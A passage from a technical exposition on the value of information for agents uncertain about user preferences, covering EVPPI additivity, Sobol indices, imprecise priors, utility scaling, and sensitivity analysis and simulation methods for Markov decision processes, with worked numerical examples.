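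In the protection example, the buyer should switch to the cheapest system if *M* is below about 7 and to the most expensive if *M* is above about 9. The chance that *M* falls in one of these ranges is 0.37, so the expected gain of €336,000 from learning *M* works out to an average of about €0.9 million per switch. For the strength of the cheapest system, the average gain per switch is almost €1.3 million, which is why that strength is more valuable to learn than *M*.

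### Why the values of separate parameters do not add up

When the better cottage costs €45 extra, learning either *s* or *g* alone is worth €7.50. Learning both is worth only €8.75, because the agent then switches only if both are €40, which has a probability of one quarter and gains €35. The two parameters are partial substitutes because good news about either one alone is enough to justify the better cottage, so learning the other as well adds little.

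Now let the better cottage cost €65 extra. If the agent learns that *s* is €40, the better cottage is still worth 40 + 20 − 65, or −€5, so the agent keeps the plain one. The same is true for *g*. Each parameter on its own is worth nothing. But if the agent learns both, there is a one in four chance that they total €80 and that switching gains €15:

| Extra cost | EVPPI of *s* | EVPPI of *g* | Both together |
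|---|---|---|---|
| €45 | €7.50 | €7.50 | €8.75 |
| €65 | €0 | €0 | €3.75 |

The family's preferences and the agent's beliefs are the same in both rows. Only the price is different.

These two cases cause different problems for an agent that ranks parameters one at a time. Suppose each question costs €5. At the lower price, each question has a net value of €2.50, so both look worthwhile. But once the agent has the first answer, the second question is worth at most €2.50, less than its €5 cost, so asking both would be a mistake. The agent can avoid this by recalculating after every answer.

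Recalculating doesn't help at the higher price, because the agent never asks the first question. Even if questions cost only €1, each has a net value of −€1 on its own. But asking about the view, and then about the garden only if the family likes the view, costs €1.50 on average and gains €3.75. The agent has to look at least two questions ahead to find this plan, and Boutilier's method for planning a whole series is designed to do that. Checking every group of parameters soon becomes impractical, since 20 parameters form more than a million groups.

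A remedy that takes only one question is to ask about the options themselves, such as "Would you pay €65 more for the view and the garden together?" A truthful answer is worth the full €3.75. The limit from the previous section doesn't apply because the answer depends on both parameters, so a list of the most valuable parameters may leave out the most valuable question.

A well-known puzzle illustrates the extreme case, where parameters are useful only together. Two experts each see a different toss of a fair coin, and someone has to estimate a number that is 1 if the tosses differ and 0 if they match. Neither toss helps alone, but together they determine the number. When the penalty is the squared error, *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives each expert's information a value of 0 alone, and the two together a value of ¼. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) constructs two signals,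 each with one part that duplicates the other signal and one part that is useless without it. The signals are substitutes or complements depending on which prediction earns more points.

For a choice between two options, there is a simple case in which we can see what tips the balance. Suppose one option leads by *m* on average, and the difference between them depends on several independent, normally distributed parameters. If one of these contributes a standard deviation of σ to the difference, its value is:

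EVPPI = σ φ(*m*/σ) − *m* (1 − Φ(*m*/σ))

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point under it. Take two parameters that each contribute €10. If the options are tied, each parameter is worth €3.99 and the pair is worth €5.64, well below the sum. If one option leads by €20, each is worth about 8 cents and the pair 50 cents, about three times the sum. One parameter is rarely enough to overturn a large lead, but two may be. Keisler (2005), in *Additivity of Information Value in Two‐Act Linear Loss Decisions with Normal Priors*, derives the conditions under which the pair is worth more than the sum in this setting.

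*The value of information from multiple sources of uncertainty in decision analysis* (1989) concludes that, for a large proportion of decision problems, the values of information from different sources are not even approximately additive.

### When the Sobol index measures the value of information

Now suppose an agent controls the heating in someone's home. It can choose any temperature *a*. The person's ideal temperature *Y* is uncertain and depends on several parameters, and their discomfort is the square of the error, (*Y* − *a*)². As when the agent had to predict the value of the train trip, the best choice is the average, and perfect information removes an expected penalty equal to the variance:

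EVPI = Var(*Y*)

If it learns only the parameter *p*, the best setting is the average of *Y* given *p*, and the expected discomfort is whatever variance remains:

EVPPI(*p*) = Var(*Y*) − E[ Var(*Y* | *p*) ] = Var( E[*Y* | *p*] )

The last step is a standard identity, the law of total variance. Dividing the EVPPI by the EVPI gives the first-order Sobol index. (The remark on this result in Straub and colleagues contains a slip. It gives the gain from learning that *p* has the value *x* as Var(*Y* | *x*), but the correct gain is (E[*Y* | *x*] − E[*Y*])².)

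With this penalty, independent parameters can't be substitutes. Their first-order indices add up to at most 100%, and any shortfall is due to interactions, which the agent can exploit only by learning parameters together. In the coin puzzle, the extreme case, both indices are zero. Borgonovo and colleagues warn that a zero on this type of measure doesn't guarantee that the result is independent of the parameter.

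The equivalence holds only when the choice is adjustable, the penalty is squared and *Y* doesn't depend on what the agent does. A different penalty can change the best action as well as the ranking. For example, if being too cold is worse than being too warm, the agent should aim above the average. Straub and colleagues discuss a lopsided penalty of this kind, for which the information value approaches the Sobol index as the penalty becomes symmetric.

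Their protection example shows how much the range of options can matter on its own. One of its parameters is the cost of failure, the damage in euros for each unit by which the load exceeds the system's strength. Like a reward parameter, it sets how bad an outcome is, not how likely it is. Its average is €30 million, with a standard deviation of €10 million. When the buyer must choose one of three systems, learning this cost is worth about €2,000, or 0.3% of the value of learning all the parameters. When the buyer can choose any strength, it is worth €61,000, or 6%.

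The figure is low because, at the example's prices and expected losses, the middle system is best for any failure cost between about €13 million and €83 million, and the true cost is almost certainly in that range. When the strength is adjustable, no single strength stays best over a range of failure costs.

The second version also differs from the first in that the uncertainty about strength grows with the size of the system, and a single uncertain factor replaces three separate strengths. The example is invented, so its percentages don't measure how much preferences matter in general. But the reasoning applies to any agent. Someone's exact weight on comfort may not matter when an agent is choosing among three hotels, but may still be worth asking about when it is setting a thermostat.

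### Whose probabilities?

All these values are averages over the agent's own prior, so they can change when the prior does. In the train booking, halving the assumed share of travellers who mind changing trains was enough to alter which parameter the agent should ask about. A prior that is too narrow is particularly harmful because it makes questions look pointless, and people who estimate probabilities by judgment tend to be overconfident, which makes their priors too narrow.

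One way to choose the prior is to learn it from other people's utilities. Chajewska and Koller assume that people fall into several types, and use a database of elicited utilities to estimate the averages and spread for each type. This replaces guesswork with data, but only for outcomes the database covers, and only if the new user resembles the people in it.

Another approach is to use a set of priors instead of one. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) applies this to a model of two ways to manage the side effects of chemotherapy. The evidence supports 12 different priors, depending on which sources the analyst trusts. Under the reference prior, perfect information is worth £329 per patient. Across all 12 priors and their mixtures, it is worth between £84 and £514, and the preferred treatment also depends on the prior. Research costing £50 per patient would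 be worthwhile under every prior, and research costing £800 under none. At £250, it would be worthwhile under the reference prior but not under some of the others. An agent could compare the cost of asking a question with the same kind of range, and worry about its choice of prior only when the cost falls within that range.

Checking the 12 priors individually would have missed the top of that range, since the highest value among them is £349. The reason is that the EVPI can be written as the smallest average regret of any option:

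EVPI = min E[ max *V*(*b*) − *V*(*a*) ]

The minimum is over the options *a*, and the maximum inside the brackets is over all options *b*. Each average is a straight line in the probabilities, and the lowest of several straight lines can only bend downwards. The lowest value over the set of priors is therefore always at one of the listed priors, but the highest may be at a mixture of them. For example, two experts who confidently recommend opposite treatments each see little point in further research, but a doctor who doesn't know which of them to believe has a lot to gain from it. The £514 comes from a mixture of 37% and 63% at which the two treatments are tied. The rule about the minimum doesn't carry over to the EVPPI or EVSI, for which either the lowest or the highest value may be at a mixture.

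Iskandar also proves a limit on how far an error in the prior can throw off the calculated EVPI. If no option can ever fall short of the best by more than €100, and the prior's probability for every event is within five percentage points of the correct one, the calculated EVPI is wrong by at most €5.

An agent whose priors disagree needs a further rule for choosing. A cautious rule is to choose the option with the highest guaranteed average, meaning its average under the least favourable prior. Information can then be worth more than it is under any single prior. Suppose one option pays 1 in the first of two states and −1 in the second, another pays the reverse, and the agent has no idea how likely either state is. Each option guarantees only −1, but an agent that knows the state can guarantee 1, so the information is worth 2. Under any single prior it is worth at most 1. If the agent can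 choose by tossing a fair coin, it guarantees an average of 0 without the information, which is then worth only 1.

Under this cautious rule, free information still can't have a negative value as long as the agent is allowed to ignore it. Iskandar gives an example in which a signal the agent must act on has a value of −½. Ignoring information may be harder when it comes from people than when it comes from laboratory data, because a user who has just answered a question usually expects the agent to act on the answer.

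### Putting different preferences on one scale

Suppose an agent is planning someone's evening. It is 60% sure that the person is a music lover, who rates a concert 1 and a dinner 0. Otherwise the person is a food lover, who rates a concert 0 and a dinner 1. The agent picks the concert, which has an expected rating of 0.6. If it knew the person's type, it could always achieve a rating of 1, so the EVPI is 0.4.

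If the food lover's ratings are multiplied by ten, the average is 0.6 for the concert and 4 for the dinner, so the agent picks the dinner, and the EVPI becomes 0.6. But a food lover with ratings of 0 and 10 makes the same choices as one with ratings of 0 and 1, even between gambles. The agent's decision and the value of its question therefore both depend on the scale of the food lover's ratings, which no choice by either person could reveal.

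More data about choices won't solve this. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) studies which differences between reward functions a given type of data leaves undetermined. The transformations it considers include multiplying all rewards by a positive constant. Boutilier (2003) examines the resulting problem for agents that average over possible utility functions, a calculation he calls "expected expected utility". He confirms that these decisions are sensitive to how each utility function is represented, and uses the axioms of decision theory to investigate when the method is sensible.

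The usual solution is to fix the two ends of the scale. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) use the best and worst outcomes as reference points and compare other outcomes with gambles between them. Setting the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1 makes all the utility functions comparable, but it assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone. The result also depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose the food lover rates a boat trip −9 and the music lover rates it 0. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the food lover's ratings become 0.9 for the concert and 1 for the dinner. The EVPI falls from 0.4 to 0.04, even if no boat trip is available.

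*intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, a LessWrong post, looks for principles that could determine how an agent unsure of its own utility function should scale the candidates. Its basic requirements include treating all strategies symmetrically and ignoring duplicates, but many ways of scaling satisfy them. A commenter objects to the symmetry requirement, partly because some outcomes are easier to achieve than others, and suggests that adding impossible outcomes should not tilt the result towards one theory.

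Money avoids most of these difficulties when the question is how much one person would pay for something. It doesn't remove them if the agent is also unsure how much a euro matters to that person. There is a further complication for people who dislike risk. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* compares two measures of what information is worth, the rise in expected utility and the highest price the person should pay. One of its examples has two decisions:

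- take nothing, or an even gamble between winning and losing $1,000
- take $1,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 90% chance of winning $2,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000

For a range of risk attitudes, knowing the outcome of the first gamble raises expected utility more, but knowing the outcome of the second is worth a higher price. The paper proves that these two measures are guaranteed to agree across decisions only if utility is linear in money. An agent that divides a limited number of questions among several tasks should therefore use the same measure for all of them, and price is easier to compare with the cost of asking.

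### Correlated preferences

The EVPPI formula allows parameters to be dependent, but the agent has to know how they are related. For the cottage that costs €65 extra, suppose that families who like sea views always like gardens, and the rest like neither. The separate probabilities for *s* and *g* are unchanged, but learning *s* now also reveals *g*, and half the time the agent gains €15 by switching. The question about the view, which was worth nothing before, is now worth €7.50. If families instead always like exactly one of the two, the total is always €40, and no question about either has any value.

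A fact that isn't in the reward function can still be worth asking about if it is correlated with the parameters that are. Whether the family has small children doesn't appear in *s* + *g* − 65, but it may be a good guide to both *s* and *g*. A tornado diagram won't show this. Chajewska and Koller's estimates account for it, because they include the correlations between utilities within each type of person. Where data are lacking, an analyst can try a range of correlations, as Iskandar does for the benefits and harms of the chemotherapy.

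### Preferences the model leaves out

Everything so far assumes that the agent considers the family's true preferences possible. Suppose one of the children has severe hay fever, so the garden is worth −€30. The agent gave this zero probability, and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero. At the lower price, it asks about the sea view, learns that *s* is €40 and books the better cottage, expecting a gain of €15. The family ends up €35 worse off than in the plain cottage. The agent had calculated that the question was worth €7.50, but asking it only harmed this family.

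Mistakes about how people answer have the same effect. If the agent believes that answers about the view are 90% accurate, it values each answer at €5.50. If the family actually answers at random, the agent will switch half the time to a cottage worth €5 less on average, so each answer costs the family an average of €2.50. Jensen's inequality still holds in both cases, but only for expectations calculated from the agent's own beliefs.

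A set of priors helps only if at least one of them includes the missing possibility. Iskandar's sets can contain different model structures as well as different probabilities, so an analyst could add a model in which gardens are sometimes a nuisance, but someone has to think of it first. The agent could also ask an open question, such as whether the family wants to avoid anything, which would probably have brought up the hay fever. But to calculate the EVSI of an open question, the agent needs a probability for each possible answer, including those that nobody has thought of.

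## Exact sensitivity results for agents that plan over many steps

The agents in the earlier examples made one choice from a short list. An agent that restocks a shop or schedules a week of deliveries makes a long series of choices, and usually has too many possible policies to compare one by one. It can still determine exactly which reward parameters matter, because they enter the calculation in a simple way.

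The standard model for such problems is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each step the agent is in some *state*, such as the number of items in stock. It takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the old state and the action. Later rewards count for less. With a *discount factor* of 0.9 per week, a reward of $100 next week is worth $90 now. The value of a policy is the average discounted total of the rewards it leads to.

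### Why a policy's value is linear in the weights

Suppose the reward at each step is a weighted sum of features, such as money spent and hours used. A policy determines how often, on average, the agent will be in each state and take each action. These frequencies depend on how the world responds to the agent, but not on what the person cares about. If the agent adds up each feature over all the expected visits, with the discount, it gets a total *F* for that feature, and the policy's value is:

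*V*(policy) = *w*₁*F*₁ + *w*₂*F*₂ + …

An agent that has to act without asking can therefore plan with the average weights, just as the booking agent did.

Uncertain transition probabilities are harder to deal with than uncertain rewards. A robot that needs *c* minutes for each attempt to open a sticky door, and succeeds with probability *p* each time, spends an average of *c*/*p* minutes at the door. If *c* is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the robot can plan as if it were 2. But if *p* is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75, the robot can't plan as if it were 0.5, because the average number of attempts is 2.67 rather than 2. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, attributes the better behaviour of problems with uncertain rewards to this difference. Some research on MDPs with unknown parameters deals only with uncertain transitions. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization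 for Parametric Markov Models* (2026), for example, puts the parameters in the transition probabilities and keeps the rewards fixed.

The agent may also learn the weights from the rewards it gets. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Suppose both possibilities are equally likely and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that knows the right action gets a total discounted reward of 10, while one that never sees its rewards can expect only 5, so asking adds 5. If the agent does see its rewards, it can try one action, switch if it gets nothing, and expect 9.5. Asking first then adds only 0.5. An assistant that acts for a person is probably closer to the agent that never sees its rewards, since it rarely finds out how much the person minded a long journey.

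### The weights for which one policy is best

Policy A is at least as good as policy B if the difference between their values is not negative:

*w*₁(*F*₁ᴬ − *F*₁ᴮ) + *w*₂(*F*₂ᴬ − *F*₂ᴮ) + … ≥ 0

This condition divides the space of possible weights with a flat boundary, and A is better on one side. Policy A is optimal in the region that lies on its better side of every such boundary. Tan and Hartman (2011), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Reward Parameters*, conclude that this region is closed and convex. "Closed" means that it includes its edges, where A ties with another policy. "Convex" means that if A is optimal for two sets of weights, it is also optimal for any mixture of them.

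The agent can therefore test a whole range of weights by checking only the extremes. If it knows the lowest and highest possible values of ten weights, there are 1,024 combinations of extremes, and a policy that is optimal for all of them is optimal for everything in between. No question about those weights could then improve the agent's choice of policy. The agent can also find the largest possible loss of a single policy by checking the extremes, because the loss is a convex function of the weights and so reaches its maximum at one of these combinations.

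The shortcut can fail if different policies are best at different corners. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (Yang, 2026) gives an example with two features, whose weights can each be anything from −1 to 1. Three plans have feature totals of (0, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 2). One of the first two plans is best at each of the four corners, so an agent that checked only the corners would discard the third. But the third plan is best for someone who gives the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, because it scores 1 and the others score 0.

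### How far one parameter can move

The agent can find the edges of the region by checking only single departures from its policy. By the Bellman equations, a policy is optimal in every state if and only if the agent can't gain by departing from it once, in any state, and then returning to it. Tan and Hartman apply this to a shop that holds up to three items. Each week, customers want zero, one or two items, with equal probability. An item sells for $150 and costs $20 to produce and $5 a week to store. Customers wait if there is nothing in stock. The manager estimates that placing an order costs $40 and that the penalty for keeping a customer waiting is $100, but is unsure of both figures. The discount factor is 0.9.

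With these estimates, the best policy is to order up to three items whenever stock falls to one or below. There are 54 possible policies, but the Bellman equations require only seven comparisons, several of which have identical figures:

| Stock | Alternative | Loss from one departure | Change if ordering cost doubles | Change if penalty doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | order nothing | $0.85 | −$19.60 | +$30 |
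| 1 or below | order up to two | $5.50 | +$12 | $0 |
| 0 or below | order up to one | $40.85 | +$20.40 | +$30 |
| 2 | order one item | $34.50 | +$28 | $0 |

(Stock below zero means that a customer is waiting.)

The third column is the *slack*, or how much the shop loses by taking the alternative once. With one item in stock, the policy is worth $858.50. Skipping the order once lowers that to $857.65, so the slack is 85 cents.

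The last two columns give the change in the slack for a 100% rise in each parameter. Skipping the order saves $40 now but leads to $20.40 in extra ordering costs later, after discounting, so the net saving is $19.60. If the ordering cost is higher than estimated by a fraction *ρ*₁, and the penalty by a fraction *ρ*₂, the policy remains optimal as long as every alternative satisfies:

slack + *b*₁*ρ*₁ + *b*₂*ρ*₂ ≥ 0

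where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the numbers in the last two columns.

To find the range for one parameter, the agent sets the error in the other to zero. A higher ordering cost favors skipping the order, which becomes the better choice once the cost is more than 0.85/19.60, or about 4%, above the estimate. A lower ordering cost favors smaller, more frequent orders, which become better once the cost is more than 5.50/12, or about 46%, below the estimate. The policy is therefore optimal for any ordering cost between $21.67 and $41.73. For the penalty, the lower limit is 0.85/30, or about 3%, below the estimate, and there is no upper limit because a higher penalty makes no alternative more attractive.

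Tan and Hartman's Proposition 1, the general formula for these ranges, appears to contain a misprint that swaps the signs of the infinite limits. It gives an upper limit of minus infinity when nothing limits a parameter from above, and a lower limit of plus infinity when nothing limits the parameter from below. The example correctly gives plus infinity as the upper limit for the penalty.

The ranges can also be too narrow, because they require the policy to be optimal in every state. As Grand-Clément notes, a policy that is optimal for a given starting point need not be optimal in states that the agent never reaches. If the shop in the example starts with no backlog and follows the policy, it never keeps a customer waiting, so what it would order in that situation doesn't matter. This doesn't affect the ranges in the example, because the alternatives that set the limits are also available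 when the shop has one item in stock, as it often does.

### Errors in several parameters at once

A single-parameter range assumes that the other estimates are correct. Tan and Hartman drop this assumption by adapting a method that Wendell proposed in 1985 for linear programming, the optimisation of linear formulas under linear constraints. They look for the largest percentage by which all the parameters can be wrong at the same time, in any direction, without making another policy better. For each alternative, the worst case is the one in which every error reduces the slack, so:

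tolerance = smallest value of slack / (|*b*₁| + |*b*₂| + …)

The minimum is over all states and alternative actions. The tolerance for skipping the order is 0.85/(19.60 + 30), or 1.7%, which Tan and Hartman round to 2%. All the other alternatives have tolerances of at least 46%.

If the agent is certain that every weight is within the tolerance, it can skip all questions about them. An advantage over most of the measures in the train example is that this doesn't require a probability distribution. But a percentage error is meaningless for a weight whose best estimate is zero, and few people's preferences are predictable to within 2%.

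The tolerance is also based on the worst combination of errors, which for the shop is a higher ordering cost together with a lower penalty. If the manager has underestimated both by the same percentage, the errors partly cancel, and the policy remains optimal however large they are. It also remains optimal if the manager has overestimated both by the same percentage, up to about 8%. An agent that knows which errors tend to occur together can often rule out the worst combination.

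### How much a wrong policy costs

The ranges show only when the best policy changes, but we can use Tan and Hartman's table to calculate how much the shop loses by keeping the old one. Suppose the ordering cost is $48, which is 20% higher than estimated and far outside the range. With one item in stock, the old policy's value falls by about $39, to $819. The best single departure from it is still to skip the order, which gains only $3.07.

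The shop can gain more by permanently changing its policy to order only when it has nothing left. After discounting, it will have one item in stock the equivalent of four times, so the total gain is 4 × $3.07, or about $12. That raises the value to $832, so keeping the old policy costs the shop about 1.5% of what it could earn. Most of the $39 fall comes from the higher cost, and no policy could avoid that part.

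The tolerance was narrow because two actions were almost equally good, so choosing the wrong one loses little money. If the manager would accept a loss of $8, the ordering cost could be almost 15% too low instead of 4%. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) uses a similar criterion for agents that can't observe their state directly: the largest error in the agent's observation model at which the policy still reaches a required level of performance.

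The same figures show which parameter the manager should investigate. Suppose each parameter is equally likely to be 20% above or below its estimate, and the shop has one item in stock:

| Parameter | Effect of a 20% rise on the policy's value | Policy optimal for | EVPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling price | +$270 | any price | $0 |
| Ordering cost | −$39.20 | $21.67 to $41.73 | $6.14 |
| Waiting penalty | $0 | $97.17 or more | $10.30 |

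On a tornado diagram for the current policy, the selling price would have the longest bar and the penalty would have none. EVPPI reverses this ranking. The price doesn't affect which policy is best because customers who have to wait still buy, so the shop sells the same amount on average under every policy. The penalty has no bar because the shop never pays it under the current policy. But it determines how risky it would be to hold less stock, and if it is $80 instead of $100, the shop should hold less.

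Learning both the ordering cost and the penalty is worth $10.30, the same as learning the penalty alone. If the penalty is low, the shop should order only when it has nothing left, whichever ordering cost is correct. If the penalty is high, it should keep its current policy. A manager who ranked the two by single-parameter range would also put the penalty first, but only by a small margin, and might then investigate the ordering cost for no benefit.

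### Adding probabilities to the policy

Chen, Ayer and Chhatwal (2015), in *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis in Sequential Decision Models*, use sampling to handle uncertainty about a whole policy. In their example, doctors treat HIV with three drugs and can switch between them at ten points in time, which gives 206 trillion possible treatment sequences. That is too many to evaluate for each set of parameters, but standard MDP methods find the best sequence without listing them all.

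They first vary one parameter at a time. They draw 10,000 values from its distribution, solve the MDP for each, and count how often the solution is identical to the original policy. The remaining percentage is the probability of decision change, applied to policies. This measure ignores how much is at stake, a weakness Felli and Hazen pointed out for single decisions. The weakness is arguably worse for policies, because a change in one rarely visited state counts as much as a completely different treatment plan.

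They then vary all the parameters together and measure how far the original policy falls short of the best one in each draw. The result is a *policy acceptability curve*. For each tolerated shortfall *d*, it shows the probability that the original policy is good enough:

acceptability(*d*) = P( value of original policy ≥ (1 − *d*) × best possible value )

At a tolerance of 20%, the original policy was acceptable with 85% confidence. In the other 15% of cases, patients and payers would lose more than 20% of the achievable benefit, but the confidence figure doesn't measure how much more.

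If both of the shop's uncertain costs are off by 20%, there are four equally likely cases. The original policy is still the best in two of them. If both costs are lower than estimated, it falls short of the best policy by $4.92, or 0.5%. If the ordering cost is higher but the penalty is lower, it falls short by $36.28, or 4.2%. The acceptability curve therefore starts at 50%, rises to 75% at a tolerance of 0.5% and reaches 100% at 4.2%. Although the errors are more than ten times the joint tolerance, the original policy is less than 5% worse than the best in all four cases.

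If we measure the shortfall in dollars, the area above the curve is the average shortfall, $10.30 here. This is the EVPI, because the original policy was the best one on average. The policy that is optimal for the average parameters is always the best on average when only the rewards are uncertain. It may not be when transition probabilities are uncertain, and the area can then be larger than the EVPI.

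The later journal article, *Sensitivity Analysis in Sequential Decision Models* (2016), says that most studies based on MDPs don't examine confidence in the policies they recommend, because the standard methods are difficult to use in practice. For an agent choosing questions, the curve's main drawback is that it covers all the parameters together, so it can show that asking something might be worthwhile, but not what to ask.

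### Solving for every weight at once

An agent can keep the reward weights as symbols and solve the problem once, rather than solving it again for each set of weights. Kinathil, Soh and Sanner (2017) do this in *Analytic Decision Analysis via Symbolic Dynamic Programming for Parameterized Hybrid MDPs* by representing every quantity as a list of cases, each with a condition and a formula. To add two lists, the computer combines every case in one with every case in the other and removes any impossible combinations. It takes the maximum over actions in a similar way, working backwards from the last step.

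One of their examples is a vehicle on a line, which can stay where it is or move five units forward at each step. It earns nothing until it reaches position 10, and from then on it earns its position number at every step. Moving costs *w* per unit. Suppose the vehicle is at position 5, has two steps left and doesn't discount the future. The solution is short enough to find by hand:

- if *w* is below 1, move twice, for a total of 25 − 10*w*
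- if *w* is between 1 and 4, move once and stay, for a total of 20 − 5*w*
- if *w* is above 4, stay, for a total of 0

From position 0, moving is worthwhile only if *w* is below 1. Kinathil and colleagues calculated the solution for 15 steps and found the same pattern, in which the range of acceptable movement penalties shrinks as the vehicle gets further from its goal.

An agent with such a solution can calculate how much asking about *w* is worth without any more planning. If it thinks *w* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 6, it plans with the average, 3, and expects a total reward of 5. If it knew *w*, its total reward would average 7.08, so the EVPPI is 2.08. The solution also shows that the agent needs to know only whether *w* is below 1, between 1 and 4, or above 4.

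Kinathil and colleagues define sensitivity as the derivative of the value with respect to the parameter, which is −10, −5 or 0 in this case. This measures value sensitivity. Decision sensitivity appears in the conditions, which show that the best plan changes at 1 and 4. For large models, derivatives are easier to calculate than these change points. Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023) compute derivatives for models with more than a million states and thousands of parameters in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, and can identify the parameters with the largest ones. But these models contain no decisions by an agent, so a large derivative doesn't show that learning the parameter would change a choice.

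If the only uncertainty is the trade-off between two objectives, an older method, parametric linear programming, is enough. It starts with the best policy for one extreme and gradually changes the trade-off, switching to a neighbouring solution whenever that becomes better. Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, use it to trade expected cost against worst-case cost when rewards are uncertain. In their machine maintenance example, reducing the worst-case cost from about 29.3 to 25.7 raises the expected cost from about 16.8 to 18.8. A decision maker can therefore accept a known increase in expected cost instead of resolving the uncertainty. Parametric linear programming is usually fast, although in theory its running time can grow exponentially with problem size.

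Any exact solution may involve too many cases to list. If we plot each policy's feature totals as a point, the achievable totals form a convex shape with flat sides. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves this for MDPs that minimise long-run average costs. Yang shows that each corner of the shape is the only best point for some set of weights, so an agent that must be ready for every possible user needs a policy for each corner. With 20 separate yes/no choices, each affecting a different feature, there are more than a million corners. Even with two features, the number of corners can grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) also notes that such solutions become hard to write down as the number of parameters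 grows.

The agent may not need the full list before it starts. In the case with 20 choices, suppose that one first action keeps all the later choices open. That action is the right start for every user, so the agent can take it immediately and ask about each preference only when it matters. Yang also describes a freight terminal with four departure bays, where no single bay is right for all possible weights, but a well-chosen pair always includes a right one. A dispatcher who can reserve both bays can wait to hear what the customer wants, while one who can reserve only one has a reason to ask first. Checking whether a given set of first actions is sufficient is hard in general, and no known method is fast for every large problem.

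### Weights that change over time

So far, each parameter has had one unknown but fixed value. Tan and Hartman also consider parameters whose values can vary by period and state. This variation can't increase the tolerance. For the shop, the tolerance falls from 1.7% to about 0.9%.

This is because skipping an order saves $40 now but leads to $20.40 in extra ordering costs later. If the ordering cost is constant, an error in the estimate affects both figures, and they partly cancel, leaving $19.60. If the cost can vary, it may be higher than estimated now and lower than estimated later. Both errors then favour skipping the order, so the figures add up to $60.40. The waiting penalty applies only in one state, when a customer is already waiting, so letting it vary doesn't change the tolerance. Tan and Hartman prove that the tolerance for an alternative shrinks exactly when that alternative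 increases a parameter's effect in one state and reduces it in another.

If the agent knows the average of each future weight, and its actions don't affect the weights, it can still plan with those averages, because the value of a policy is linear in all the weights. But an agent that learns today's weight no longer learns next month's as well. Suppose the manager learns that this week's ordering cost is 20% higher than usual. If the rise is permanent, skipping one order gains $3.07. If the cost will be back to normal next week, skipping the order gains $7.15, because the shop avoids the high price altogether. Waiting becomes worthwhile at a temporary rise of just over 2%, compared with 4% for a permanent one. The manager therefore needs to find out how long the higher cost will last as well as how high it is. Similarly, an assistant whose user says "I'm in a hurry" needs to know whether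 that applies to this trip or to all of them.

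## Estimating the value of information by simulation

The EVPPIs for the shop were easy to calculate because each uncertain cost had only two possible values. An agent with a dozen uncertain weights, each of which could take almost any value, has too many combinations to list, so it has to estimate the averages from random draws. This is hard because the EVPPI contains one average inside another.

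### Nested Monte Carlo

The most direct method follows the definition. To estimate the EVPPI of a parameter *p*, the agent:

1. draws a value of *p* from its distribution (the outer draw)
2. keeps that value fixed and draws all the other parameters many times (the inner draws)
3. averages each option's utility over the inner draws, and records the highest average
4. repeats steps 1 to 3 for many values of *p*, and averages the recorded figures
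5. subtracts the value of the best option without any information

The number of utility calculations is the product of the number of outer draws, inner draws and options. With 1,000 draws at each level and three options, the agent needs 3 million calculations for one parameter, and it has to repeat the process for each additional parameter. *Estimating the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information in Health Economic Evaluations* (Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio, 2015) cites a recommendation of about 10,000 draws at each level, or 100 million combinations, and warns that complex models may need more.

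Using fewer inner draws saves time but makes the estimate too high. An average of a few draws is partly luck, and in step 3 the agent picks whichever option had the most. For the train booking with options X, Y and Z, we can calculate what nested Monte Carlo would give on average:

| Inner draws | Value of the trip, *T* | Cost of an hour, *h* | Cost of changing, *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €20.50 | €20.50 | €20.50 |
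| 10 | €3.45 | €9.27 | €14.32 |
| 100 | €0.02 | €7.51 | €13.60 |
| True EVPPI | €0 | €7.50 | €13.60 |

With a single inner draw, the agent chooses as if it knew everything, so the estimate for every parameter equals the EVPI. With ten draws, *T* still appears to be worth €3.45, and an agent that could ask about it for €3 would pay and gain nothing. The error is almost gone with 100 draws, but it would shrink more slowly if two options were nearly tied.

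*Nested Expectations with Kernel Quadrature* (Chen, Naslidnyk and Briol, 2025) compares how many evaluations several methods need for a typical error of 0.01. Nested Monte Carlo needs on the order of 1 million or 100 million, depending on how smooth the problem is. Spreading the draws evenly instead of randomly can reduce this to about 100,000. Multilevel Monte Carlo, which corrects many rough estimates with a few precise ones, needs about 10,000. The paper's own method gives each draw a weight that accounts for the function's smoothness, and may need only hundreds or thousands. In a treatment decision with 17 background variables, it was more accurate than nested or multilevel Monte Carlo for the same amount of computation. This is encouraging because the paper's proof assumes smoothness, but the maximum over options in the EVPPI has a kink wherever the best option changes.

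Many agents can skip the inner draws. If utility is a weighted sum, its average given *p* depends only on the averages of the other weights given *p*, which are their ordinary averages when the weights are independent. Madan, Ades and colleagues (2014), in *Strategies for Efficient Computation of the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information*, looked for ways to rewrite models so that such shortcuts apply more often. For example, the time the robot needs at the sticky door, *c*/*p*, is linear in 1/*p*, so the robot can plan with the average of 1/*p*.

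The shortcut is less useful when the weights are correlated and the agent has only a sample of plausible combinations, as it often will after updating on a few answers. The agent then has to estimate the average of one weight given another.

### Regression on a single set of draws

The regression method needs only one set of draws for all the parameters:

1. Draw all the parameters together, say 10,000 times.
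2. Record the utility of every option for each draw.
3. For each option, fit a smooth curve of utility against *p*.
4. At each draw, find the option with the highest curve.
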